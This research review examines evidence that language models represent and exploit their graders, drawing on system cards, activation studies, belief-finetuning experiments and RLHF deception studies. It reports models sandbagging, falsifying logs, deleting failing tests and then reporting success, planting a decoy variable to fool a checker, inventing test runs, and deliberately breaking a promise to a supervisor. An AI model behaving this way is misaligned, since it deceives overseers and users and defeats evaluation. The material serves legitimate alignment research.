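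In the log test, falsification fell from 95.2% to 0.7%, and metagaming fell with it. The model may have learned to keep honest logs for the reasons its developers intended, in which case it has no need to think about who is scoring them. Or it may still work out that graders punish falsified logs, but no longer write this down. Either way, the logs would be honest and the reasoning wouldn't mention a grader, so we can't tell from these figures which explanation is right. OpenAI is still looking for a way to tell. If the model became convinced that nobody would ever check the log, it would be more likely to falsify it under the second explanation than under the first.

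In the third test, metagaming more than doubled, and deliberate underperformance rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. OpenAI thinks the released model was at least partly trying to avoid restrictions on its deployment or abilities. Models can therefore reason about an evaluator with aims other than a high score, so such reasoning alone is poor evidence of reward-seeking.

Metagaming was much rarer in real use. Human reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01% of sampled conversations from OpenAI's internal use of its coding agent, Codex, and in about 0.03% of model turns in a sample of ChatGPT traffic. The samples involve different models, so the rates aren't comparable. The model didn't show awareness that it was in real use in any of the confirmed cases. Part of the gap is probably due to alignment tests deliberately creating conflicts between the task and the rules, which ordinary requests rarely do. The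 rates exclude anything a model represented but didn't write down.

### Graders in the activations

Anthropic looked for unwritten reasoning about graders with a natural language autoencoder, a tool that turns a model's activations at a single token (a word or word fragment) into a short English description. The tool sometimes invents details, so a description that mentions a grader is evidence that the model associates its situation with grading, but doesn't prove that the model is reasoning about a grader.

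Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a case from training in which the instructions forbade macros, Python and scripts. The model used macros anyway, and at the top of its script it added an unused variable with a name indicating that it hadn't. A tool for describing activations labeled those at that point a "trick to obscure intent from code-checking heuristics", although the model wrote nothing about a grader.

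In the other case, the model had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its solution broke a sixth test, so it deleted the file containing that test and later reported success without mentioning the deletion. According to the prompt, most of its reward depended on the failing tests, which gave it an obvious reason to think about grading. It never wrote about grading, but descriptions of about 10% of the tokens mentioned a grader, and some of those descriptions concerned a possible penalty for deleting tests.

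The false variable comes close to claim 4, with an automated checker as the target. It did nothing in the script, so its only apparent use was to mislead a checker. But the model could also have added it out of habit, if reassuring labels had earned reward before. Anthropic calls such unwritten reasoning rare and didn't test whether it affected what the model did. For the deleted test, a second tool, which splits activations into many separate features, found a feature for knowingly breaking rules but none for graders. Anthropic suspects this tool was too limited to find one.

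Claude Opus 4.8 showed both written and unwritten signs of representing its graders. Early in training, while operating a computer through the screen, it sometimes speculated about graders that nobody had mentioned. Before scheduling a social media post, for example, it listed what a grader would probably check. When a user gave a publication date that had already passed, it speculated that the grader's clock might show an earlier date instead of asking the user what to do. Anthropic found this concerning because it implied that the model, at that stage, prioritized appearing successful over actually succeeding.

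Opus 4.8 also sometimes considered what a grader could verify. In one test of dangerous capabilities, a version without the usual training to refuse harmful requests had to trade off two requirements. It favoured the one that was easier to check, reasoning that the grader probably couldn't verify the other. Distinctions like this make it useful to represent an evaluator's beliefs, as in the example of the two raters who differ only in whether they have a list of correct answers. But this is a single episode, and the model wrote out its reasoning openly.

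Anthropic saw no clear examples of such overt speculation in the final version of Opus 4.8. To look for unwritten cases, it took tens of thousands of episodes from across the training run, decoded the activations at 50 random tokens in each into descriptions, and had another model judge them. In about 5% of episodes, the descriptions indicated awareness of a grader that neither the prompt nor the model's text had mentioned. The 5% figure is an average over training, so it can't establish that the early written reasoning later became unwritten.

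Sampling 50 tokens could make the figure too low or too high. If a fraction q of an episode's tokens carry signs of a grader, and the tool reads every token correctly, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − q)⁵⁰.

For q = 10%, as in the case of the deleted test, this is 99.5%. For q = 1% it is only 39%, so most brief thoughts about graders would go unnoticed. The same formula applies to false alarms. If the tool and the judge together wrongly flagged one token in 1,000, they would flag 4.9% of episodes that contained no such thoughts. Anthropic has some evidence from other early experiments that the tool's references to graders weren't simply made up, but it doesn't trust the method to give precise rates. The 5% therefore justifies further investigation, though it is a poor estimate of how common the phenomenon is.

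Anthropic also classed 0.5% of episodes as exploitative, meaning the model seemed to adapt its behaviour to game the grader. This count includes episodes whose prompts mentioned grading, and many of them may be harmless. The 5% figure covers a different set of episodes, so we can't conclude that a tenth of the episodes with silent awareness were exploitative.

### Nominal and exploitative awareness

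Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards, contains a more detailed study. The study uses a somewhat different version of the model, which limits what it can establish about the released one. Anthropic distinguishes nominal awareness, in which the model only registers that a grader exists, from exploitative awareness, in which it considers how the grader will interpret its actions. A student has nominal awareness if she remembers that an essay counts towards her degree, and exploitative awareness if she adds a reference because she thinks the marker likes references.

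Anthropic divided its coding environments by how likely they were to let a model exploit a language-model grader. For each episode, it then used the surrounding text to judge whether the descriptions of 50 random tokens showed nominal awareness, exploitative awareness, or neither. Both kinds were more common in the high-risk environments, and exploitative awareness occurred almost nowhere else. Most awareness was nominal, and the model hardly ever put either kind into words.

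To check the descriptions, Anthropic built probes from pairs of sentences. One sentence said only that the assistant was writing code, and the other added, for example, that a language model would judge its style. The probes responded more strongly in the high-risk environments and, within those environments, to episodes that the first method had flagged. This agreement makes it less likely that the tool invented the graders. Together the two methods give good evidence for claim 1, that information about the grader can be read from the activations.

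Both kinds of awareness increased during training in the high-risk environments, and nominal awareness increased more. Anthropic also ran a monitor that read only the model's written reasoning and flagged references to guidelines or instructions absent from the task, which could be a sign that the model was imagining a grader. The monitor flagged more episodes as training went on, but always far fewer than activation readings did. The rise in awareness fits the prediction that training on graders favours representing them, and its concentration in high-risk environments fits the idea that models use what they know about graders only where this earns reward.

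### What happened when Anthropic suppressed it

To test whether these representations affected behaviour, Anthropic built a steering direction from two sentences. Both said that the assistant was writing code, but only one said that it would be graded. While the model worked, Anthropic subtracted a little of this direction from its activations, keeping the amount small enough that the damage to output quality was negligible. It repeated the experiment with two more directions, built from sentences saying that the assistant was exploiting a language model judge, one of which specified that it did so through its style.

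Anthropic measured three habits in what the model told users about its code:

- It hedged minor decisions by calling them judgement calls.
- It advertised its own good conduct.
- It announced that it had followed the user's instructions.

All three habits became less common when Anthropic suppressed grader awareness. Graders also rewarded the model's behaviour less, which suggests that the model had learned the habits because graders liked them. The substance of its solutions changed much less, although Anthropic didn't measure this formally.

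In the first habit, a grader seems to have rewarded small displays of doubt, and the model displayed more doubt when it represented the grader. This is almost the reverse of what the assistant that hides its doubts does. A model could thus learn to express or conceal uncertainty because of who is scoring it, whether or not the uncertainty matters to the reader.

This is the best evidence so far for claim 2, that a representation of the evaluator affects the output. But subtracting the direction made from the sentence about style reduced the reward most, and that direction may carry information about style itself. Subtracting it could suppress some mannerisms directly rather than through a representation of a grader. This objection applies less to the other directions because their sentences don't mention style.

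Even if the effect does depend on the model representing a grader, the model need not represent anyone's false beliefs. Representing that graders like it when the model says it followed the instructions would be enough, and the model's claim to have followed them may be true. A model that makes this claim whenever it represents a grader is tailoring its presentation to an evaluator, which is a weaker finding than an intention to deceive one.

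Further results suggest that some of this behaviour is reflexive. Anthropic found little grader awareness in transcripts of real coding work inside the company, so the model could evidently tell training from use to some extent. Anthropic then made training prompts more realistic by rewriting the user's message and adding elements of the software people normally use with the model. These changes reduced the three habits and the reward, but lowered grader awareness only modestly. Other features of the prompts must therefore have helped trigger the habits, much as notes about a lucky red armband triggered harmful advice in the 2024 experiment.

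Anthropic saw no egregious increase in misaligned behaviour when it suppressed grader awareness. It didn't try strengthening that awareness to see whether the model would exploit its instructions more, so a link between representing graders and cheating remains untested.

Suppressing Opus 4.8's representation of being tested had different effects from suppressing its representation of being graded. Anthropic found that the model became more likely to deceive people unprompted and to leave out important facts. Steering along unrelated directions, made from sentences about a train, also caused some misbehaviour, though generally less, and all the steering reduced output quality. Anthropic tentatively concludes that awareness of being tested may make the model slightly more honest. That would be expected if the model had learned that tests reward honesty. Representing an evaluator can make a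 model more or less honest, depending on what it expects the evaluator to reward.

### Later models

Later results suggest that awareness doesn't always grow with training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports how often the model wrote about a grader that the prompt hadn't mentioned. It did so in most of the longer coding episodes at the start of reinforcement learning, and the rate stayed roughly constant afterwards. In environments that train alignment and general helpfulness, the rate was around 5% at the end of training.

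A model that writes about graders from the first day of reinforcement learning must have acquired the tendency earlier. It may have picked it up from training text that earlier models wrote, or from general knowledge of how companies train models. Reinforcement learning would then only have had to preserve it. In o3, by contrast, remarks about alignment tests were rare at first and became more common during reinforcement learning. Mythos 5 also showed a rise, but Anthropic mainly measured activations, and the rise occurred in selected environments. The three results suggest that the starting point and the mix of environments matter a great deal to how far a model represents its graders.

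*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, quotes Anthropic's figures for the next model, Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of audit conversations, a judge decided that readings of the model's internal state connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. Cheema points out that Anthropic gives little idea of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or by how much. The audits also tested finished models, so the rise doesn't show that Mythos 5.2 represented its graders more during training.

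*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick experiment on a task designed to tempt models into cheating. When a line was added to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour, Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. This is early evidence that Fable 5.2 adjusts its behaviour to what it reads about an evaluation, though the line might also have reminded it to behave well.

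While reviewing other runs, peralice, a human evaluator, at first thought an automatic grader had wrongly accused Fable 5.2 of cheating, because the model's explanation of its solution seemed honest. In fact, the model had reported numbers that differed materially from the ones in its code. Nobody reported looking at the model's activations, so it is unknown whether it intended to mislead.

### From graders to readers

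A model could represent its grader in detail without representing how its words affect a reader. In one of Anthropic's audits, an early version of Mythos 5.1 spent many simulated months supporting a user who had become heavily dependent on it. Nobody had mentioned grading, but descriptions of the model's activations included "reward-model scoring example". The user resembled the gameable users in the 2024 experiment, whose approval taught a small model to give harmful advice. Mythos 5.1 refused to make major decisions for the user and kept recommending friends and a therapist, so if it was aiming for a high score, it was apparently doing so by giving good advice.

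Other cases concern false or incomplete statements to users. Opus 4.8 sometimes gave up a correct claim when a user objected, and a feature that Anthropic labels "not legitimate" became active when it did. Mythos 5.1 told a user that one version of a game's computer opponent "wins decisively" in its test runs, although it had run no tests. Descriptions of its activations included "inventing a narrative of having run the experiment". Both models seem to have represented that something was wrong with what they were saying.

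In some episodes from Anthropic's review, the model appeared to represent a caveat as important and then left it out of its answer. This matches the assistant that hides its doubts almost exactly. The episodes came mostly from an early version of Mythos 5.1. Anthropic selected them because a monitor had already flagged them as concerning, so they can't show how common the pattern is.

When a model omits a caveat it knows to be important, it leaves out more than a stock phrase, which counts against the simplest version of the implicit view. But the model might have omitted the caveat to keep the answer short or out of a general habit of sounding direct. Claim 4 also requires the model to represent that the reader will be misled and that this will win approval, and to use that representation in deciding what to leave out. In Anthropic's examples, the model represents a grader in some episodes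 and a falsehood in others. It represents both in the case of the unused variable, but the trick there was aimed at an automated check, and nobody has tested whether the representation caused it.

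## Whether behaviour follows what the model believes about its grader

A model can represent its grader and still ignore what the grader rewards. Researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested whether a model's beliefs about its grader guide its behaviour by changing those beliefs and checking whether the behaviour changed too. The team included Bronson Schoen of Apollo and Jenny Nitishinskaya of OpenAI, who wrote the metagaming study.

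The simplest way to give a model a new belief is to put a statement in its prompt. Højmark and colleagues describe a test in which a user asked a version of o3 from late in training for a random odd number, while a seemingly stray block of metadata indicated that a grader rewarded even ones. The model answered 4. But capable models are often suspicious of such statements. In some tests, the model sided with the user because it thought graders would reward that, so its reward seeking looked like loyalty to the user.

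### Two copies with opposite beliefs

The team therefore changed the models' beliefs by training them further (finetuning) on invented news articles, manuals, staff memos and other documents, all written as though some claim were true. One set described an OpenAI code grader that rewards list comprehensions, which build a list in a single line of Python. Another set described a rival authority that favours for-loops, which build the list item by item. The rival was the worldwide community of people who write code with AI, OpenAI's leadership, or a fictional EU law. Each set contained about 4,600 documents.

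The measurement has three steps:

1. Finetune one copy of the model on documents in which the grader favours comprehensions and the rival favours for-loops.
2. Finetune a second copy on documents in which the two preferences are the other way round.
3. Give both copies the same programming tasks and count how often each uses comprehensions.

The grader gap is the difference between the two rates:

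grader gap = rate when the grader favours comprehensions − rate when the grader opposes them.

If the first copy uses comprehensions in 70% of its answers and the second in 30%, the grader gap is 70 − 30 = 40 percentage points. A model with a fixed habit of using comprehensions 70% of the time would have a gap of zero, and a model that followed the rival could have a gap of −40 points.

The documents described each party's preferences but not how models behaved. Nothing rewarded comprehensions either, so any change in behaviour was the model's own adaptation. Both copies' documents contained about as much text favouring comprehensions as for-loops, so the copies could behave differently only by using what they had learned about which party preferred which style.

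### Why a single belief would not be enough

Suppose the researchers had taught the model only that the grader rewards comprehensions, and it had started to use more of them. It might have done so to get a higher reward from the grader, because it inferred that users like comprehensions too, or because thousands of documents had made comprehensions prominent.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* describes an early run in which the researchers trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then taught it about an EU regulation favouring comprehensions. The model reasoned that the leadership would want its code to comply with EU law, and switched to comprehensions. In the early runs, behaviour shifted by roughly the same amount whichever authority the documents described, so the researchers couldn't tell from the shift whom the model was trying to please.

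A simplified model shows how a conflict between two authorities helps. It uses log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the rate of comprehensions. Let b be the model's usual leaning towards comprehensions, k the strength with which the documents affect it, and w_G and w_R the weights it gives to the grader and the rival. The two copies then have log-odds of

b + k(w_G − w_R) and b − k(w_G − w_R),

and the gap between them is

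2k(w_G − w_R).

The usual leaning b cancels out, and so does any extra prominence the documents give to comprehensions in both copies. This leaves the weight of the grader relative to the rival, multiplied by how well the documents worked.

Many of the results are in log-odds because a rate already near 0% or 100% can move only a few points further. A rise from 90% to 98% is 8 points and a rise from 30% to 70% is 40, but both multiply the odds by 49/9, or about 5.4, so they are equally large in log-odds.

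### The gap over o3's training

The team applied the method to four successive versions of o3 from the capabilities training that preceded any safety training. It used three choices of coding style: comprehensions or for-loops, single or double quotation marks, and code that handles errors gracefully or stops when something goes wrong. With three choices, six pairs of authorities and two directions of conflict, each version of o3 needed

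3 × 6 × 2 = 36 finetuned copies.

The gap in the grader's favour grew over training against all three rivals, averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks. When the documents set users against OpenAI's leadership, or either of them against EU law, the gap stayed small and changed comparatively little. So training didn't simply make o3 more obedient to whichever authority the documents described.

Under the simplified model, the grader gap could also grow without later versions giving graders more weight. If o3 gave users, leadership and EU law about equal weight, the gaps between them would stay near zero however well it learned the documents. A later version that learned the documents better, with a larger k, would then show a bigger grader gap, and the comparisons without a grader can't rule this out. The researchers separately checked whether later versions learned the documents better, or reasoned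 at greater length and so had more chances to recall them. They concluded that neither explanation adequately accounted for the rise.

The rise was also uneven. It was clear on short Python exercises and on a task that tempts the model to break a promise. On coding tasks that include an ethical dilemma, the researchers estimated only a 0.17 probability that the gap between grader and users had grown, so it probably shrank. They don't know why. In some settings, the models may have recalled the documents less often or had less reason to think about graders.

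### Honesty that depends on the grader

Changing quotation marks to please a grader is harmless, so the researchers also tested a more serious behaviour. They wrote documents in which the grader rewarded finishing a task by any means and OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty, or the reverse. They then gave the models a programming task that required administrator rights. To get those rights, a model had to promise its supervisor never to use a particular editing tool, which it needed to finish the task.

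| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A second test, on falsifying records, showed the same pattern. The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded, much more than the early version's did.

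In the late version, documents in which the grader rewarded completion left the rate of promise-breaking close to what it had been before finetuning, while the opposite documents cut it sharply. A model that already assumed graders reward finished tasks would respond this way. But all the documents discussed honesty at length, and the researchers suspect this alone made the models more honest. In the early version, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking.

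In one transcript, the late version recalled in its written reasoning that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It worked out that the grader runs unit tests and would fail an unfinished task, and decided to promise not to use the tool and then use it anyway. It wrote, "This is explicit deception". The researchers chose this transcript as an illustration, so it isn't evidence of how often the model reasoned this way.

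The transcript contains nearly everything claim 4 requires. The supervisor grants the rights only after receiving the promise, so the supervisor's false belief is a step toward the reward, and the model calls its plan deception before carrying it out. But the model deceives the supervisor to satisfy the grader. In approval training, the person deceived is also the one who gives the reward. An assistant that hides its doubts doesn't have to choose between two authorities, and it could please its rater without ever considering that it has misled them.

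The models also acted on the grader's preferences more often than they wrote about them. In separate tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, two versions of o3 reasoned about a grader in 30–32% of transcripts and took an action aimed at the grader in 39–42%. In at least 7% of transcripts, the model took such an action without writing about the grader. It may have represented the grader silently in those cases or followed a habit.

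### Models whose aims were known in advance

To test whether the method could distinguish reward-seeking models from others, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights. They trained one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python exercises, the gap correctly identified whom each version had been trained to please. When the researchers set the grader against users, the version trained to please graders had a gap of 81 points.

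On the other three sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to its training, because the original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader and this version had learned its new preference less well than the others. That is plausible, and the training did shift the model towards users. But this explanation also means that the method can fail to identify a weakly held aim.

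A more demanding test used gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, two models that Redwood Research had trained on programming tasks with unit tests and that had learned to cheat by changing the test files. In short Python exercises, the average grader gap for comprehensions was 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 points in the version that had learned to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 points to 15. Redwood had independently got the impression that the training had changed gpt-oss-120b more deeply.

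These results are hard to explain if the models had learned only to edit test files. Editing test files has nothing to do with how a model writes a list, and the documents never mentioned cheating on tests. Training on one way of satisfying a grader apparently made gpt-oss-120b more responsive to a grader's unrelated preferences, as the argument from generality predicts.

However, the finetuning may have changed more than the models' beliefs. Afterwards, the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b edited the test file in only 2% of attempts at a task with an impossible test, no more often than the original model. It still passed the impossible test more often than the original model (39% against 16%), by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test required. It had kept some tendency to cheat, but the way it cheated after finetuning isn't reliable evidence of how it cheated before.

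### From automated graders to people

The belief experiment strongly supports claim 3, at least for coding tasks. Models changed their behaviour when they learned new facts about a grader, which a fixed habit can't explain. The experiment supports claim 4 less strongly, because most of the measurements concern coding style, which a model can adapt without representing anyone's false belief.

The evidence on how this tendency develops comes from one training run of one model, without safety training. The released o3 may have behaved differently. The method also depends on models believing invented documents, and *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* warns that more capable models might notice the intervention and hide their preferences. If a new model showed no gap, researchers couldn't easily tell whether it was indifferent to graders or had failed to recall the documents.

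The documents might also have made the models think about graders when they otherwise wouldn't. In one transcript, the late version of o3 treated a simple request for a Python function as a probable training exercise, recalled that the grader likes single quotation marks, and used them throughout. A model that has just read thousands of documents about OpenAI's graders may be unusually quick to suspect that it is being trained. The gap shows which authority a model follows once it has beliefs about both, but it is weaker evidence of how often the model thinks about graders in ordinary use.

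The biggest limitation for approval training is that the grader was a program. The people in the experiment were the worldwide community of AI users, whose opinion did not affect o3's reward during its capabilities training. That o3 readily sided with the grader against them therefore doesn't mean it would ignore people who rated its answers. A model trained on users' clicks might learn to treat users as o3 treated the grader. Testing this would require measuring whether the gap in favour of users grew over that training.

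### When a prompt names the evaluator

A much smaller experiment found no sign that a model gave special treatment to reward models. It used a version of Llama 3.3 70B whose training had taught it to exploit reward models' biases and then to conceal this. An independent researcher told the model that reward models, peer reviewers or general readers preferred some feature, such as bullet points or mentions of historical figures. There were five features, three kinds of evaluator and three questions, with 50 answers for each combination:

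5 × 3 × 3 × 50 = 2,250 answers.

The model's answers contained the preferred feature 80.0% of the time for both reward models and peer reviewers, and 78.4% of the time for general readers. The difference could easily be due to chance. However, with 750 answers per evaluator, the true rate for reward models could also be up to about 6 points higher than for general readers. That upper limit should probably be somewhat higher, because all the answers came from a few repeated prompts.

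This is weak evidence against reward-seeking because the evaluators never disagreed. A model that sought only high scores from reward models could still use bullet points for general readers, since doing so would not lower its scores. Højmark and colleagues' early runs had the same weakness. They produced similar shifts for every authority, even in models trained to please one in particular.

The scoring was also crude. An answer counted as using bullet points if it contained more than three line breaks, and as mentioning historical figures if it contained the digits 16, 17 or 18. Many answers would have passed without any instruction, and the experiment didn't include a prompt without a stated preference for comparison. It also didn't test whether the model represented reward models differently in its activations, or whether it would have favoured them when the prompt didn't mention their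 preferences. The result does count against the idea that merely naming a reward model makes a model of this kind much more compliant.

### Habits that survive correction

Some behaviour doesn't seem to respond to new facts at all. Users of Claude Fable 5 describe telling the model that one of its mannerisms doesn't work on them. They say the model agrees, explains why it doesn't work, sometimes with accurate details they hadn't supplied, and then does it again. Users of Claude Opus models similarly complain that the models keep exaggerating their success after accepting the user's objection.

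These reports are informal. Nobody counted the lapses or compared them with the model's behaviour when no one had complained, and people are more likely to remember the times a correction failed. A complaint may even make a mannerism more likely by mentioning it. But the complaints are common and easy to check, and some come from people who use the models for hours every day. They are decent evidence that the pattern exists, though we can't reliably estimate from them how common it is.

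If the model kept the mannerism to please this particular user, it should have stopped when the user complained. It should also have stopped if it was imagining a grader who watched the user's reactions, because that grader would see that the user was annoyed. But a grader with a fixed rubric would keep rewarding the mannerism whatever this user thought of it. Persistence after a complaint therefore rules out some aims but doesn't prove that the behaviour is a reflex.

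The complaints don't contradict the belief experiment, because the users changed what the model believed about them, while Højmark and colleagues changed what the models believed about the grader. When Anthropic's steering experiment suppressed Fable 5's representation of being graded, some of the model's mannerisms became less common. Those mannerisms may depend on that representation even though they don't adapt to the user. The model wouldn't have to work out afresh what the grader wants, because a reflex could be stronger whenever the model represents a grader.

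One programmer who works with these models almost daily has argued that their irritating behaviour in ordinary use consists of reflexes. A researcher who had worked on both the metagaming study and the belief experiment objected that the evidence for models adapting to graders was growing and that the programmer was relying too much on personal experience. The programmer called the belief experiment interesting and did not dispute its conclusion, but claimed only that reflexes explain the annoyances of everyday use, whatever models do in training or tests.

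The researcher considered this narrower claim much more reasonable. Both accepted that models sometimes adapt to what they believe a grader wants, and that the extent probably depends on the context. They still disagreed about how often this happens in ordinary work, and neither had figures to settle it. The programmer couldn't recall GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, ever cheating on an everyday task. The researcher thought most people find that models exploit loopholes fairly regularly in ordinary coding, and the programmer accepted that other users might see this.

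### Whether the task looks graded

GPT-5.6 Sol behaves very differently in tests than outside them. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to extract information about secret tests. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* reports that METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. Sol would be of little use to programmers if it behaved like this everywhere.

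One explanation is that models pursue reward when a task looks graded, and otherwise show only habits from training. Training tasks tend to have a clear goal, a set of tools and a definite way to check success, whereas a conversation about how to organise a program has none of these. Højmark and colleagues allow for a similar explanation. They treat reward-seeking as a property of a model in a particular kind of situation, and suggest that a model might reason about graders in agentic tasks but, in ordinary chat, rely on rules of thumb about what satisfies users.

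The programmer offers an informal comparison in support. When Claude models were given a numerical score to raise, they soon found solutions that satisfied the scoring method but missed its purpose. When they were given the same criteria as guidance, without a score, their work was much closer to what the programmer wanted. The score may have made the task look graded, but it also let the models see which changes raised it, so they could have found the loopholes by trial and error without thinking about a grader.

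Tests and ordinary work also differ in other ways that could explain the contrast:

- Graded tasks often run for a long time without supervision, while a person who chats with a model corrects it every few minutes. Some people who leave models working for hours until a set of tests passes return to find that the model has disabled the hardest tests.
- Developers choose difficult tasks for training and testing, and models may cheat mainly when they are stuck.
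- Many everyday requests offer no opportunity to cheat, because there is no answer key to find and no test to alter.

A model might also pursue reward in ordinary use without anyone noticing. If developers train it on realistic conversations and grade them by broad criteria that are hard to guess or exploit, the easiest way to score well would be to do what the user wants. A reward-seeking model would then behave just like a model that aims to help, until helping the user no longer scored best. Good behaviour in everyday conversations is therefore weak evidence that a model has stopped taking graders into account.

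The idea that context matters is less comforting when applied to the assistant that hides its doubts. O3's capabilities training rewarded success on hard tasks, so a casual chat looks quite unlike the situations in which it earned reward. But an assistant trained on users' clicks earned its reward in casual chats, so an ordinary question from an ordinary user looks just like a graded task.

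## Whether detectors of intent would catch the manipulation

Even if approval training produced an explicit representation of what evaluators believe, a detector would still have to recognise it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the most direct test so far in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard form of approval training. They then measured how often people accepted the models' mistakes and tried to find those mistakes with a probe.

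### More convincing but no more correct

Wen and colleagues chose two tasks with known answers. In one, a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, a coding model of the same size wrote Python programs. They trained the question-answering model in two ways, once with a reward model built from people's judgements of similar arguments and once with one built from users' votes on a public website that compares chatbots. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

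People then judged the models' outputs without knowing whether each output came from before or after this training. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes for each question and could consult the passage. Ten students had ten minutes for each program and could run it.

| Task and reward | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after | Judgements that were mistaken, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for this task | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
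| Questions, general reward model | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the share of correct outputs barely changed. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs written after training, so they weren't being lazy.

The trained question-answering model invented more convincing evidence and defended one answer throughout, whereas the earlier version sometimes switched partway through. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that people found hard to read, so they relied on tests. One of its programs passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set.

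None of this requires a model of the evaluator, because rewarding programs for passing two easy tests will favour programs that pass easy tests, whatever the network represents. The probe was supposed to detect more than the test results show.

### A probe trained on two sentences

Wen and colleagues adapted a probe that other researchers had used on a "sleeper agent", a model deliberately trained to write flawed programs whenever a trigger appears in its prompt. The probe's training set was two short exchanges in which a person asks the assistant whether it is a helpful AI. The assistant answers "no" in the exchange that represents bad behaviour and "yes" in the other.

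The original probe had scored 99.3% AUROC on the sleeper agent. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen bad output higher than a randomly chosen good one, so guessing scores 50%. Wen and colleagues tried to improve the method by training a small neural network on the activations. They tested many settings and several layers of the model, and kept the best score. Their version also worked well on the sleeper agent, but it did little or no better than chance on their own approval-trained model.

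Keeping the best of many scores usually makes a method look better than it is, so this was a clear failure. It supports their conclusion that a method's success at detecting planted deception is a poor predictor of its success at detecting misleading behaviour that training produces unintentionally.

A negative result from the probe is weak evidence that an approval-trained model had no intent to mislead. The probe had to separate wrong outputs from right ones. This is easier in a sleeper agent, because anything in the activations that registers the trigger will also mark the flawed programs. An approval-trained model that writes a faulty program may not represent the fault at all, or may represent it in a way that has nothing to do with denying that it is a helpful AI. The probe would miss the problem in both cases, just as it would if the model misled people by habit.

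### The missing text

Ignorance became a more likely explanation after Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the experiment's code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* Carroll had also worked on the 2024 experiment with simulated users. All three accept that approval can reward misleading people, but they doubt that the experiment they examined shows this happening under ordinary training.

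In the question-answering task, the reward models scored each answer and argument without seeing the passage, so they couldn't check whether an answer was right but could still reward an argument for sounding plausible. The code also cut the passages given to the model in training from an average of about 5,000 tokens to 482. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check whether the remaining text was enough to settle the answer, and it classified the text as insufficient for 88.6% of the training examples. In their rerun of the original setup, the trained model chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

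They then repaired one of the three settings, the one with questions and the general reward model. They gave both models the full passage, which meant switching to Llama 3.1, and asked the model to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% over training, whereas in the original experiment it ended at about 50%.

In a further run, Chandna and colleagues cut the passages again but kept the other changes. Accuracy stayed close to chance but didn't fall as the reward rose, whereas it had fallen in the original setup. The missing text therefore explains why the model couldn't get better at the task, but not fully why the original model got worse. Llama 2 or the prompts may have contributed to that decline. Chandna and colleagues also didn't repeat the study with human evaluators, so we don't know how convincing people would find the repaired model's remaining mistakes.

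Chandna and colleagues left the other two settings unrepaired. The programming task had milder faults. Its code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited the model's programs to 384 tokens. That limit might have encouraged dense code, which is harder for people to check, but they doubt that it explains most of the effect.

Wen's team replied that they had deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model, to imitate people who have too little time to check a long text. They had never prompted the model to deceive anyone or rewarded it for doing so, and they pointed out that many developers can't afford to train on long texts. They still think their models' deception was unintended, though they accept that intention is a matter of degree.

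The reply is reasonable for the reward model, because real raters often approve answers they haven't checked. It is less convincing for the model in training. Cutting the passages that model is given doesn't imitate a hurried rater, and a company training a model to answer questions about documents would normally let it read them.

Nobody in this exchange reran the probe, so its measured failure stands. But if the tested model had learned from passages like these, it usually had no information during training about whether its answers were right. At most, it could have represented that it was guessing while giving confident arguments, like the assistant that hides its doubts. Two sentences about being a helpful AI are unlikely to detect that state. A missed mistake should count against a detector of intent only after someone establishes that the model represented its answer as wrong.

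### An aim that auditors did find

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave a model an aim, trained it to keep the aim secret, and asked four teams of researchers to find out what was wrong with it.

Researchers trained Claude 3.5 Haiku further on invented documents describing 52 biases of reward models. According to the documents, reward models give recipes higher scores for including chocolate, even where it doesn't belong, and give answers lower scores for recommending a doctor. The researchers then rewarded the model for exploiting 47 of the biases. It also exploited the other five, though it had never been rewarded for doing so. It exploited new biases described in its prompt too, and did this more when the prompt attributed them to reward models than to other evaluators, such as mathematicians.

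| Team | What it could use | Found the aim? | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model weights, training data, sparse autoencoders | Yes | 1.5 |
| 2 | Model weights, training data, sparse autoencoders | Yes | 31 |
| 3 | Model weights and training data only | Yes | 10 |
| 4 | Conversations with the model | No | More than 70 |

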